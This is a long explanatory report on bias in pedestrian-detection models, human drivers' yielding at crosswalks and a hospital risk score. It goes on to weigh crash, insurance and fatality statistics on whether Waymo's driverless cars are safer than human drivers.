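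A smaller gap between the miss rates for adults and children doesn't always make children safer. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, a detector called Cascade R-CNN missed about 5% of adults and 27% of children, while another, CSP, missed about 38% of adults and 50% of children. CSP has the smaller gap, at about 13 percentage points against 22, but it misses children nearly twice as often. A regulator that limited only the gap could approve the more dangerous detector. Setting maximum miss rates for both children and adults would avoid that.

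In daylight the detectors missed men and women about equally often, but at night they missed women more often, by 3.5 percentage points in the first version of the paper.

#### Pose and hidden legs

A detector can also do badly with people who are standing a certain way, not just with easily named groups such as children and women. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. Software sorted the pedestrians by the position of their legs and elbows, the direction they faced and which joints were hidden.

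At one common setting, the detectors' miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people in mid-stride. It was 3 points higher for people side-on to the car than for people facing it, and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away. Straight elbows raised the miss rate by 4.9 points. Hidden ankles, knees or hips had the largest effect, raising it by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head.

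These patterns are dangerous, even if overlooking people with straight elbows would not normally be called discrimination. Someone who steps out from behind a parked car is usually side-on, with their legs hidden. The patterns may also add to the risk for children, since a bonnet that hides an adult's legs can hide most of a six-year-old. Khoshkdahan and colleagues didn't compare children with adults, so this added risk is only a guess.

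Of the detectors tested, Cascade R-CNN had the lowest overall miss rate and the smallest differences between poses. Further training on pictures of pedestrians reduced most of the differences in another detector. At least for pose, improving a detector may also reduce its bias.

### From photographs to cars on the road

None of this shows how often a Waymo misses a child, because the detectors are research models that work from single photographs. A Waymo also has radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and works in the dark. A car can brake for an object in its path without identifying it as a person.

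A moving car also has many chances to detect the same pedestrian. If it had five independent chances per person, at the average miss rates that Li and colleagues found, it would miss 1.6% of children all five times (0.4389^5) and 0.08% of adults. The gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to about 1.5, but a child would be over 20 times as likely as an adult to go undetected. In practice, repeated chances help less than this because they aren't independent. A child crouching behind a bin, for example, is hard to detect in every frame.

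Brandão expects that accidents will probably show a different bias from photographs because of lidar and repeated views, but warns that lidar data can be unbalanced too. A small body reflects fewer laser pulses, just as it fills fewer pixels. The photographs give engineers good reason to check whether their cars detect children late, but they can't show how large the problem is or whether a particular company has already solved it.

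### How human drivers treat people at crosswalks

Human drivers also show racial bias. Goddard, Kahn and Adkins (2015), in *Racial Bias in Driver Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks*, sent three Black and three white men to a marked crosswalk without traffic lights in downtown Portland, Oregon. The men took turns approaching as if to cross while observers counted the cars that passed before one stopped. Over 88 trials with 173 drivers, twice as many cars passed the Black men as the white men, and the Black men waited 32% longer.

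This was a controlled experiment, so differences in where or when Black and white people walk can't explain the result. But it used one crosswalk and six men, and drivers may have reacted to something about the men other than race. It also measured courtesy and obedience to the law more than danger, since a driver who passes a man waiting at the kerb has usually seen him.

In a follow-up in Las Vegas, *Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes*, one Black woman and one white woman crossed wide roads in a rich and a poor neighbourhood. The first driver in the nearest lane stopped for a woman waiting at the kerb 70.7% of the time in the poor neighbourhood and 51.5% in the rich one. Drivers also stopped less often for the white woman at the kerb in the rich neighbourhood than in the poor one. But once the women had stepped into the road, where they were in more danger,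 significantly more cars in the rich neighbourhood drove through the crosswalk in front of the Black woman than in front of the white woman. Because the study used only one woman of each race, a difference in walking pace could have produced the same result.

*Unyielding Bias* (Wolman, 2025) describes the largest study, which observed ordinary pedestrians rather than actors. A team at the University of Texas at Austin recorded more than 1,000 hours of video at two intersections. The video showed over 20,000 crossings, including more than 3,000 in which a pedestrian encountered a driver. Drivers were less likely to yield to men, people with darker skin and people who looked homeless, such as someone pushing a shopping cart of belongings. These groups also crossed against the signal or away from the crosswalk more often, but after the researchers accounted for this, drivers were still less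 likely to yield to people with darker skin and people who looked homeless.

These studies don't show whether people or machines are more biased, because Li and colleagues measured whether software found a person in a picture, while the crosswalk researchers measured whether a driver chose to stop. The crosswalk studies used adults or didn't report on children, so they can't show whether drivers have the age gap found in detectors. Drivers did show bias against Black pedestrians, but no similar bias has been established in detectors now that the 7.52-point gap has disappeared.

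#### Could a car learn to pass the same people?

Chandra Bhat, the engineer who leads the Texas project, told Wolman that if a company trained a car on the team's footage, "it would replicate what we're seeing now". Nobody at the company would have to intend this, just as nobody would have to intend a model to copy how motorists pass cyclists in helmets. The footage would show people's skin and clothes, which help to predict whether drivers stop.

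Bhat was making a prediction, and the team hasn't trained such a car. The risk is greatest for a company that trains its cars purely to imitate people. Waymo also scores its cars on obedience to traffic law, which generally requires a driver to yield to anyone in a crosswalk. This scoring should discourage the worst behaviour, but it may do less to protect someone still waiting at the kerb, where the car has more discretion.

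Outsiders could check this without anyone's permission by repeating the Portland experiment on a street that many driverless taxis use. The results would be easier to interpret than Portland's, because every Waymo with the same software is in effect the same driver, whereas the Portland team observed 173 different people and could describe only their average. Researchers would have to finish before the next big software update or repeat some of the trials after it.

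### Why crash counts can't settle the matter

Driverless cars rarely hit people, so it is hard to tell from crash records whether they hit some groups more than others. One comparison of driverless cars with human drivers includes only seven driverless-car crashes that injured a pedestrian.

Suppose one in ten pedestrians near those cars belongs to some group. If the cars treat everyone alike, about 0.7 of the seven crashes should involve that group. If the group's members face twice the risk of other pedestrians, every 10 of them count as 20, out of a new total of 110 instead of 100. Their expected share then rises from 10% to about 18%, or 1.3 crashes.

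| With seven crashes | Equal risk | Doubled risk |
|---|---|---|
| Expected crashes involving the group | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Chance that none involves it | 48% | 25% |
| Chance that two or more involve it | 15% | 37% |

No result that is at all likely would distinguish the two cases. If none of the seven victims came from the group, a company might present that as proof of fairness, but it would happen a quarter of the time even if the group's risk were doubled. Two victims from the group might bring angry headlines, but two or more would occur 15% of the time with no bias. Researchers would need about 125 injury crashes to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk by the usual statistical standard. They would also need to know how many people from the group the cars had passed, which no crash report records.

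A fleet that hurts very few people is good news, but it takes a long time to show whether it hurts them evenly.

### What access a real test would need

An auditor could answer the question much sooner with the company's recordings, because they include ordinary encounters as well as crashes. For each pedestrian, the auditor would want to know how far away the car was when it first detected the person, whether it slowed, and how close it came. If cars detected 2% of adults and 3% of children too late, comparing about 3,800 encounters with each group would probably reveal the difference, and a large fleet could record that many quickly.

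The auditor would need the raw recordings as well as the car's list of pedestrians, because the list leaves out anyone the car never detected. Often the car detects a pedestrian eventually, and the auditor can then work backwards through the recording to see how long it took. To find the pedestrians it never detected, people would have to look through a sample of the footage.

Someone also has to label the pedestrians by age and skin tone, preferably without knowing what the car did. This labelling adds to the privacy problem that any audit of recordings raises, and Brandão notes that some countries may restrict photographing children. To protect privacy, the company could keep the footage and let the auditor take away only the totals.

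Recordings don't show what the car would have done if a child had stood where an adult did. To find out, the auditor needs to run the complete software, with lidar and radar data as well as camera images, on pairs of scenes that differ only in the pedestrian. Tests on a closed track with adult-sized and child-sized dummies would show whether the simulated results hold for a real car.

### A health score with the wrong target

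Even a thorough test can miss a bias if it measures the wrong thing, as happened with a score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra-care programmes. These programmes offer people with complicated illnesses support such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who need them most.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these scores with unusually full access to its inputs, its objective and what later happened to the patients. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

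Black patients had to be considerably sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the cut-off for qualifying automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. The researchers calculated that this share would have been 46.5% if equally ill patients had been treated alike.

The cause was the score's objective. Its makers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but hospital databases don't record need directly, so they trained the model to predict what each patient would cost. Sicker patients usually cost more, but a patient who can't get time off work or doesn't trust the clinic costs less than an equally ill patient who sees a specialist every month, and so gets a lower score. In the hospital's data, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses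 than white patients on average, but cost only 12% more.

Checking the score against the costs it was designed to predict would not have revealed this bias. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the score was fair by that measure. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the score with illness, which is what the hospitals cared about.

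The same thing can happen when people supply the answers treated as correct. *From Algorithm to Bedside* points out that image software for skin disease and the dermatologists who label its training pictures both do worse on darker skin. An auditor who checked the software against those labels would miss any mistakes the software and the dermatologists shared.

### Is machine bias easier to find and correct?

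Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on both the hospital study and the proof about risk scores, argued in the New York Times in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. He had earlier helped send out nearly 5,000 invented job applications in a well-known experiment, which found that those with typically white names got about 50% more replies. That experiment took months and left no obvious way to change the employers, while the hospital study needed mainly data and statistics and came with a remedy.

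The argument holds only if machine bias is easier to measure than human bias and someone willing to report it can get the evidence. The owner must also be able to correct the bias, and must do so before it causes more harm than the people the machine replaced.

#### Measuring it

The argument's best-supported claim is that bias is easier to test for in software than in people. A researcher can give software the same case twice with one detail changed, and its output won't be affected by fatigue, memory of the first attempt or being watched. A crosswalk experiment on human drivers needs actors, observers and days on the street, and measures only the average behaviour of whoever drove past.

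Measurements of machines can still be wrong, as the skin-tone figure shows. But Li and colleagues released their code, data and labels, so others can rerun the whole test, whereas nobody can repeat the Portland study with the same 173 drivers.

Finding a badly chosen target is harder, because someone has to think of comparing the score with something else. Software may help. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method on the hospital problem, using records from 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, to judge whether total cost, avoidable cost or the number of chronic conditions was the least biased target. The method can compare only targets that are already in the data, so it wouldn't help where nobody had recorded patients' illnesses.

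#### Getting at the evidence

Secrecy weakens the argument more. Obermeyer and colleagues call their access a rare opportunity, because companies usually keep widely used algorithms secret. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms*, Obermeyer later said of the bias in the tool they studied that "no one caught it", including its maker, the hospitals, the doctors and the patients.

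Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* notes that the study named neither the algorithm nor its developer, and that eight of the largest US health insurers declined to comment. Patients couldn't tell from the study whether their own hospital used the score.

Much of this secrecy is unnecessary. In his written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) argued that buyers and regulators can judge an algorithm by its predictions alone, if its maker says plainly what it predicts. The Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model this way. Cars are harder to test because the company holds the recordings as well as the software.

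Human reasoning is at least as hard to inspect as any company's software. A driver who doesn't stop for a Black pedestrian may not know why, and has no log to hand over. But drivers act in public, where researchers can count what they do, while most people scored by a hospital never learn of it.

#### Correcting it

The hospital score was easy to improve. Its maker confirmed the bias in records of more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new version. According to HealthExec, a model that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. For drivers, Bhat calls for education, awareness and a change in social norms, all of which are slow. Cities can often protect pedestrians without changing anyone's attitudes, for example by installing a traffic light, but only one crossing at a time.

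Some machine biases are harder to fix. Adding pictures of children to the training data doesn't remove any bias caused by their height. Removing race from a formula can even make bias worse. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a medical risk tool that underestimated the risk for Black patients when it ignored race, partly because their records of family illness were less complete. Including race raised Black patients' share of the upper half of predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%.

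A machine's owners also have to want to correct its bias. Omar recounts in *Unabashed Bias* that the hospital score's maker defended the score as accurate for its original purpose and called on its customers to ensure that disadvantaged patients got effective care. The score did predict costs well, but this response left each hospital to compensate for a fault that the maker could have removed for all of them.

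More than four years after the study, Obermeyer told the Senate that many of the biased algorithms it covered "remain in use today", even though researchers had published the cause in a leading journal and shown how to fix it, and senators had written to the big insurers. This is the strongest evidence against the argument as people usually put it.

#### Scale

Affecting many people doesn't by itself make a biased machine more harmful than the people it replaces, though critics often argue that it does. Suppose 1,000 doctors each choose among 1,000 patients, and a hospital chain replaces their judgement with one score. The same million patients are at risk either way, and if the score is half as biased as the average doctor, they are better off from the first day.

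A score makes the bias the same everywhere it is used. Some of the 1,000 doctors will have been fair, and a patient whom one turned away could try another, but a patient whom the score ranks too low will get the same rank at every hospital that uses it. This correlated error may be harder to notice than a car entering a closed freeway lane, because nothing visibly goes wrong. A score also costs little, so hospitals may use it in cases where no doctor would have made a choice before, which would increase the number of people affected.

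Uniformity helps only if somebody looks for the bias and can require a fix. Obermeyer suggested to the Senate that public health programmes pay for an algorithm only after testing it on independent data, both overall and for each protected group. Obermeyer has a stake in the idea because he co-founded a company that runs such tests, though it offers them free with charitable funding. A state that licenses driverless taxis could similarly require separate detection distances for children and adults before it renews a permit.

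## Whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers

Whether driverless cars are safer depends heavily on which crashes count. Between mid-2021 and the end of 2024, Waymo reported 372 crashes on public roads over about 50 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel, or 7.4 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.1 crashes per million miles, counting only those reported to police, which makes Waymo's rate look 83% higher.

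But Waymo had to report almost any contact, including a scratched bumper, and few people call the police about a scratch. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full paper behind the IIHS result, counted only the crashes that a person would probably have reported. That lowered Waymo's rate to 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate.

### How to build a human benchmark

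A crash rate is the number of vehicles in crashes divided by the miles all the vehicles drove. The human benchmark is the same rate for human drivers, and it must cover similar roads, places and crashes.

Crash rates depend on where cars drive, because dense streets are more dangerous. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. The city's average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving downtown should have its rate compared with 5.2, the rate people would have if they drove where the taxis do. Waymo adjusts its benchmark this way. It starts with police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

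Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers must also count the same thing. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Comparing it with 1.9 would make a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look over 70% worse than them.

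The last adjustment is for crashes that nobody reports to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides human drivers' injury-crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. It does not make this adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments. The 32% is a national estimate, and the true share in San Francisco or Phoenix may differ.

### Waymo's own figures

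By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares their crashes with the number Waymo would expect average human drivers to have over the same distance. It includes crashes regardless of fault, and the counts in the first three rows were calculated from Waymo's published differences.

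| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected from people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% fewer |
| Motorcyclist injured | 8 | 43 | 82% fewer |

The gap is widest for injury crashes between vehicles whose paths cross at a junction, where Waymo had 15 against an expected 404. It is narrowest for rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, because careful driving can do little to prevent an inattentive driver from hitting the car from behind.

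Waymo's researchers published an earlier round of this work in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and sorted crashes into eleven types. Waymo's overall crash rate was significantly lower than the human benchmark at every level of severity tested, and its rate was not significantly higher for any of the eleven types. Its rate of injury crashes at junctions was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

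Waymo's data is public, so anyone can check how much its headline figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than expected depends on the company's choices. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number falls from 1,024 to about 696, and the reduction is 74%. If San Francisco, which accounts for over half of the expected injury crashes, is left out, the reduction in the other four areas combined is 73%. Either change makes Waymo's advantage smaller, but most of it remains.

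### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues instead began with 1,692 federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, covering every company running highly automated cars. Many were duplicates or updates, since a company and its contractor might both report the same crash. Removing them left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped those that weren't crashes, happened off public roads, or occurred while a person was driving the automated car, along with two whose descriptions were missing. That left 736.

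Three researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They always counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but usually not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They judged that 159 of the 736 crashes, or 22%, were or might have been serious enough to report. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo.

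| City | Waymo's driverless miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

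The Austin figure means very little, because one fewer crash would have made Waymo's rate there 48% lower than the human rate. For all four cities combined, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is 60% to 75% below the human rate. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

A test that asks what a reasonable person would do is subjective, but the researchers would have had to misjudge many crashes to change the conclusion. They counted 64 driverless Waymo crashes as police-reportable, including every doubtful case, and judged another 308 too minor. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so the researchers would have had to wrongly dismiss 139 of the 308 for the rates to be equal. Only 25 of the 64 were clear cases, and counting those alone would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate.

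In the study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often than into a human-driven car, though that difference could just about be due to chance. This is some evidence against the common complaint that driverless cars brake so oddly that other drivers hit them. Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was 19% higher than human drivers', but this estimate was based on three crashes, and the uncertainty ran from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's larger data set has 9 cyclist injury crashes against an expected 65, so a real disadvantage with cyclists is unlikely.

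Teoh and colleagues matched roads less closely than Waymo does. Their figures for human drivers cover whole urban areas and every kind of vehicle. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slow streets make serious crashes less likely, but they have more junctions, parked cars and cyclists per mile, so it is hard to tell whether the difference favours Waymo or the human drivers.

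### Why the San Francisco figures are so far apart

Waymo estimates that its injury crash rate in San Francisco is 90% below the human rate, whereas the IIHS figure for the city is 35% below. Much of the gap arises because the two figures cover different kinds of crash.

| San Francisco | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all police-reportable crashes | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
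| IIHS, injury crashes | 0.31 | 1.28 | 76% lower |
| Waymo, injury crashes | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |

The 35% includes crashes that only damaged vehicles, and Bay Area police seem to record relatively few of those. Injury crashes make up 53% of human drivers' police-reported crashes there, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Arizona's lower damage threshold for reports, $300 instead of California's $1,000, may explain some of this difference. But if San Francisco police don't report many minor collisions, the recorded human crash rate is too low, which makes Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is.

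For injury crashes alone, the two sources reach much closer conclusions, although their injury crash rates for human drivers differ by a factor of five. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. Waymo's cars drove mainly within the city of San Francisco during the IIHS study, but the IIHS human rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and quieter surroundings. Waymo's benchmark gives the most weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most.

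Waymo's geographical match is better in principle, though it depends on the company's own model of risk within the city. Even using the figures least favourable to Waymo, its higher injury rate of 0.67 and the lower human rate of 1.28, its cars would have about 48% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The true figure for San Francisco is probably much closer to 90% than to 35%, but the 90% is only a rough estimate.

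### Which human should be the standard?

All these figures compare Waymo with the average driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading messages. A sober, attentive driver is a harder standard. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in simulations, as it did after the Santa Monica crash, but nobody can calculate a real crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because no agency records how many miles people drive in that state.

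If half of all human injury crashes were removed from the benchmark, Waymo would have 64% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark instead of 82% fewer. Careful drivers would match Waymo only if they had less than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes. Some people may well manage that, so a cautious driver who takes a Waymo probably gains much less safety than the 82% figure suggests.

Driverless cars also benefit from being newer than the average driver's car, and insurance claims give some idea of how much this helps. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims against Waymo for damage or injury to other people with claims against human drivers from the same postcodes. Claims cover many crashes that the police never record, and they reflect blame more than crash counts do because people usually claim against the driver they think was at fault. Over the first 3.8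 million miles, property-damage claims were 76% lower for Waymo than for human drivers, and there were no injury claims against Waymo.

A second study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. These figures imply that drivers of the newer cars had roughly 14% fewer damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, so having a newer car explains only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

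Driverless taxis replace professional drivers, so those drivers may be the most relevant comparison. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College in New York and the advocacy group Open Plans reported that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail and taxi drivers, but that Waymos had fewer injury crashes overall. According to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026), a single crash made up one-third of the statistical case against Waymo, which implies that the case rests on only three crashes.

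If three crashes are 1.5 times the professional rate, professional drivers would have had two over the same distance. A fleet as safe as those drivers would have three or more by chance about 32% of the time. The comparison also sets Waymo's driving around the country against driving in New York, where its cars had never carried passengers. Gothamist reports that the researchers cite discrepancies in the city's data on serious crashes. Professional drivers may be much safer than the average driver, but this comparison doesn't establish whether they are safer than Waymo.

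### What the deaths can show

Fatal crashes are so rare that even the 271 million miles Waymo's fleet had driven by the end of June 2026 are a small sample. The human drivers in the IIHS data were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one for every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have been in about six fatal crashes.

Two fatal crashes were known to have involved a driverless Waymo by that date. On January 19, 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a person driving a Tesla at 98 mph hit the line of stopped cars. The crash killed someone in another car, which bumped the Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, hit the back of a Waymo turning into a car park and was thrown into the path of another car. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that the motorcyclist died in hospital.

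A third death followed in Dallas on August 7, 2026, when a car struck a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). No agency publishes a running total, so there could be other deaths that drew less attention.

Waymo did not start any of these crashes. But the figure for human drivers, one per 45 million miles, also includes many drivers who were not at fault, so a fair comparison has to include crashes that Waymo did not start.

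Waymo's two fatal crashes are fewer than the six expected at the human rate, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time. Using the national rate of one per 56 million miles, the expected number falls to 4.8 and the chance rises to 14%. If Waymo's true rate were 80% below the human one, in line with its injury figures, it would expect 1.2 fatal crashes and would be in two or more about a third of the time. The deaths therefore fit a fleet five times as safe as human drivers well and an equally safe one poorly, but they don't rule out equal safety.

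#### How many miles would be enough?

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman calculates how far a driverless fleet must travel without a fatal crash to show that it is probably as safe as human drivers. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, the chance that an equally dangerous fleet has none over a given distance is e raised to the power −(miles ÷ 100 million). This chance falls to 5% at 300 million miles, so a fleet that drives that far without a fatal crash is probably no worse than people.

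Koopman estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years to drive the required distance if it kept providing 50,000 paid rides a week, its pace at the time. The company then grew so fast that it had nearly covered that distance by June 2026.

But each fatal crash raises the required mileage. At the IIHS rate of one per 45 million miles, a fleet needs about 136 million miles to pass the same test with no fatal crashes, about 286 million with two, and about 352 million with three. At its spring 2026 pace of roughly 17 million miles a month, Waymo would have passed 286 million miles in late July, shortly before the Dallas crash raised the requirement to 352 million. It would then have reached that total in late November if nobody else had died. Koopman has since suggested that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

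#### Counting deaths in the same way

A dispute in January 2026 shows how easy it is to get the arithmetic wrong when comparing fatality rates. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), a Bloomberg article, cited a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley. Waymo's cars had then driven 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, or about one per 64 million miles. American drivers as a whole average about 80 million miles per death, so Waymo seemed worse.

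The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* pointed out that these figures measure different things. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles before they collide and one person dies, there has been one death in 200,000 miles, but each car has been in one fatal crash in 100,000 miles. The second method gives Waymo's figure of 64 million miles per fatal crash, compared with 56 million for human drivers. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles involved, which gave Waymo a third of a death in Tempe and a seventh in San Francisco, a total of 0.47 in 127 million miles. By that count, Waymo's death rate was well below that of human drivers, although a single death in a crash involving no other vehicle would have tripled its total.

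Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they are a better guide. Waymo's table lists three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, too few to be plausibly explained by luck if its true rate were the same as that of human drivers. It would be surprising if a fleet with so few serious injuries killed as many people as human drivers do. But this could happen if the crashes it failed to avoid were unusually deadly, perhaps at high speed, or if one software fault hurt many people at once.

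### Objections to the crash figures

Some researchers distrust the figures because Waymo supplies them. Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, told Zipper that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" and lacked the raw data. Waymo does publish its mileage and a list of its crashes, which others can match with federal records. Understanding AI's Timothy Lee told The Argument that nothing obvious was missing from the crash statistics, but that they would be more credible if someone outside the company did the analysis. IIHS did an outside analysis six months later. It still had to rely on Waymo's mileage and crash descriptions, but a company would find it hard to hide many crashes that injured people or set off airbags.

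Empty cars make injury rates harder to compare. Koopman notes that a robotaxi spends about half its miles empty and the other half with perhaps one person inside, so it carries half a person on average. An ordinary taxi always has a driver and carries a passenger about half the time, for an average of one and a half people. If both crashed equally often, the robotaxi would hurt a third as many of its own occupants.

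Driving without passengers makes Waymo's injury figures look better. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty, and 81% of their crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% when someone was on board. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's rate of crashes with a deployed airbag was also 82% lower than that of human drivers. Empty seats don't protect pedestrians either, and injury crashes involving pedestrians fell more than those involving any other road users in Waymo's table. Liu also suspects that robotaxi passengers wear seat belts less often, which would make each crash more dangerous. In the IIHS sample, at least one person was unbelted in 5 of the 33 occupied Waymos.

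#### Software that keeps changing

A human driver's past record helps predict how they will drive next week, but a bad software update could immediately make a fleet's record irrelevant. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates, counting their miles from zero again. Under such a strict rule, a company that made major updates every few months would never collect enough miles to draw conclusions about serious injuries.

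Waymo's record has been steady through many updates. Waymo (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes through March 2026, when its cars had driven just over 220 million miles, and the figure was the same in June. If the injury rate had doubled in those three months, the overall reduction would have fallen to about 79%. That drop would probably have been visible, but the effect of a 10% rise in the injury rate would not have been.

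Crash rates also miss faults that haven't yet hurt anyone, such as the one that sent cars past school buses.

Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that companies can't claim a car is safe without disclosing how much remote assistants help it. This disclosure matters little for judging a fleet's past safety, because the record already includes the assistants' help. It matters more if a company adds cars faster than assistants, because each assistant then covers more cars than when the record was set.

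#### More driving

Safer cars could still cause more crashes in total if they led to more driving. In Zipper's example, cars that are 20% safer than human drivers but increase driving by 30% would raise crashes by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that Waymos in California travel 0.71 empty miles for each mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for ride-hail cars in New York, which is about 15% more driving for the same passenger journey.

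At Waymo's actual crash rates, the increase in driving is much too small to cancel the safety benefit. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so each mile of human driving would have to become more than five miles of Waymo driving before injuries rose. Using the IIHS figure of 68%, it would have to become about three. The objection is much stronger for people who would otherwise have taken a bus or train, because buses and trains are far safer than cars and the switch adds a car to the road without removing a human driver.

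#### Single bad incidents

Koopman also doubts that net statistics will settle the public argument, and predicts in a reply to a reader that people will compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time, because society will demand it. Examining single incidents helps to find faults and assign blame, and a car that drives past a stopped school bus needs fixing however good the fleet's average is. But it is a poor way to decide whether to allow the cars at all, because it leaves out the crashes they avoid.

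### What Waymo gets wrong, and where the figures stop

Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. In 12, something hit a stopped Waymo from another direction, and in another 12, a vehicle or cyclist ran into a moving one. Two involved no contact with the Waymo. Blame seemed mixed or unclear in the other four, including the one in Santa Monica. These accounts come from Waymo's own reports, which tend to describe other people's mistakes.

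The clearest mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place. In Arizona a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked but ran over the teenager's foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US Route 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV driver steering around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

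Waymo's published comparison excludes that crash because it covers only surface streets and counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. Requiring contact matches police data, since officers don't usually list a vehicle that nothing hit. But this requirement is fair only if people block lanes about as often as Waymos do, and a Waymo may stop on a freeway because it has reached the edge of its permitted area, which people rarely have reason to do.

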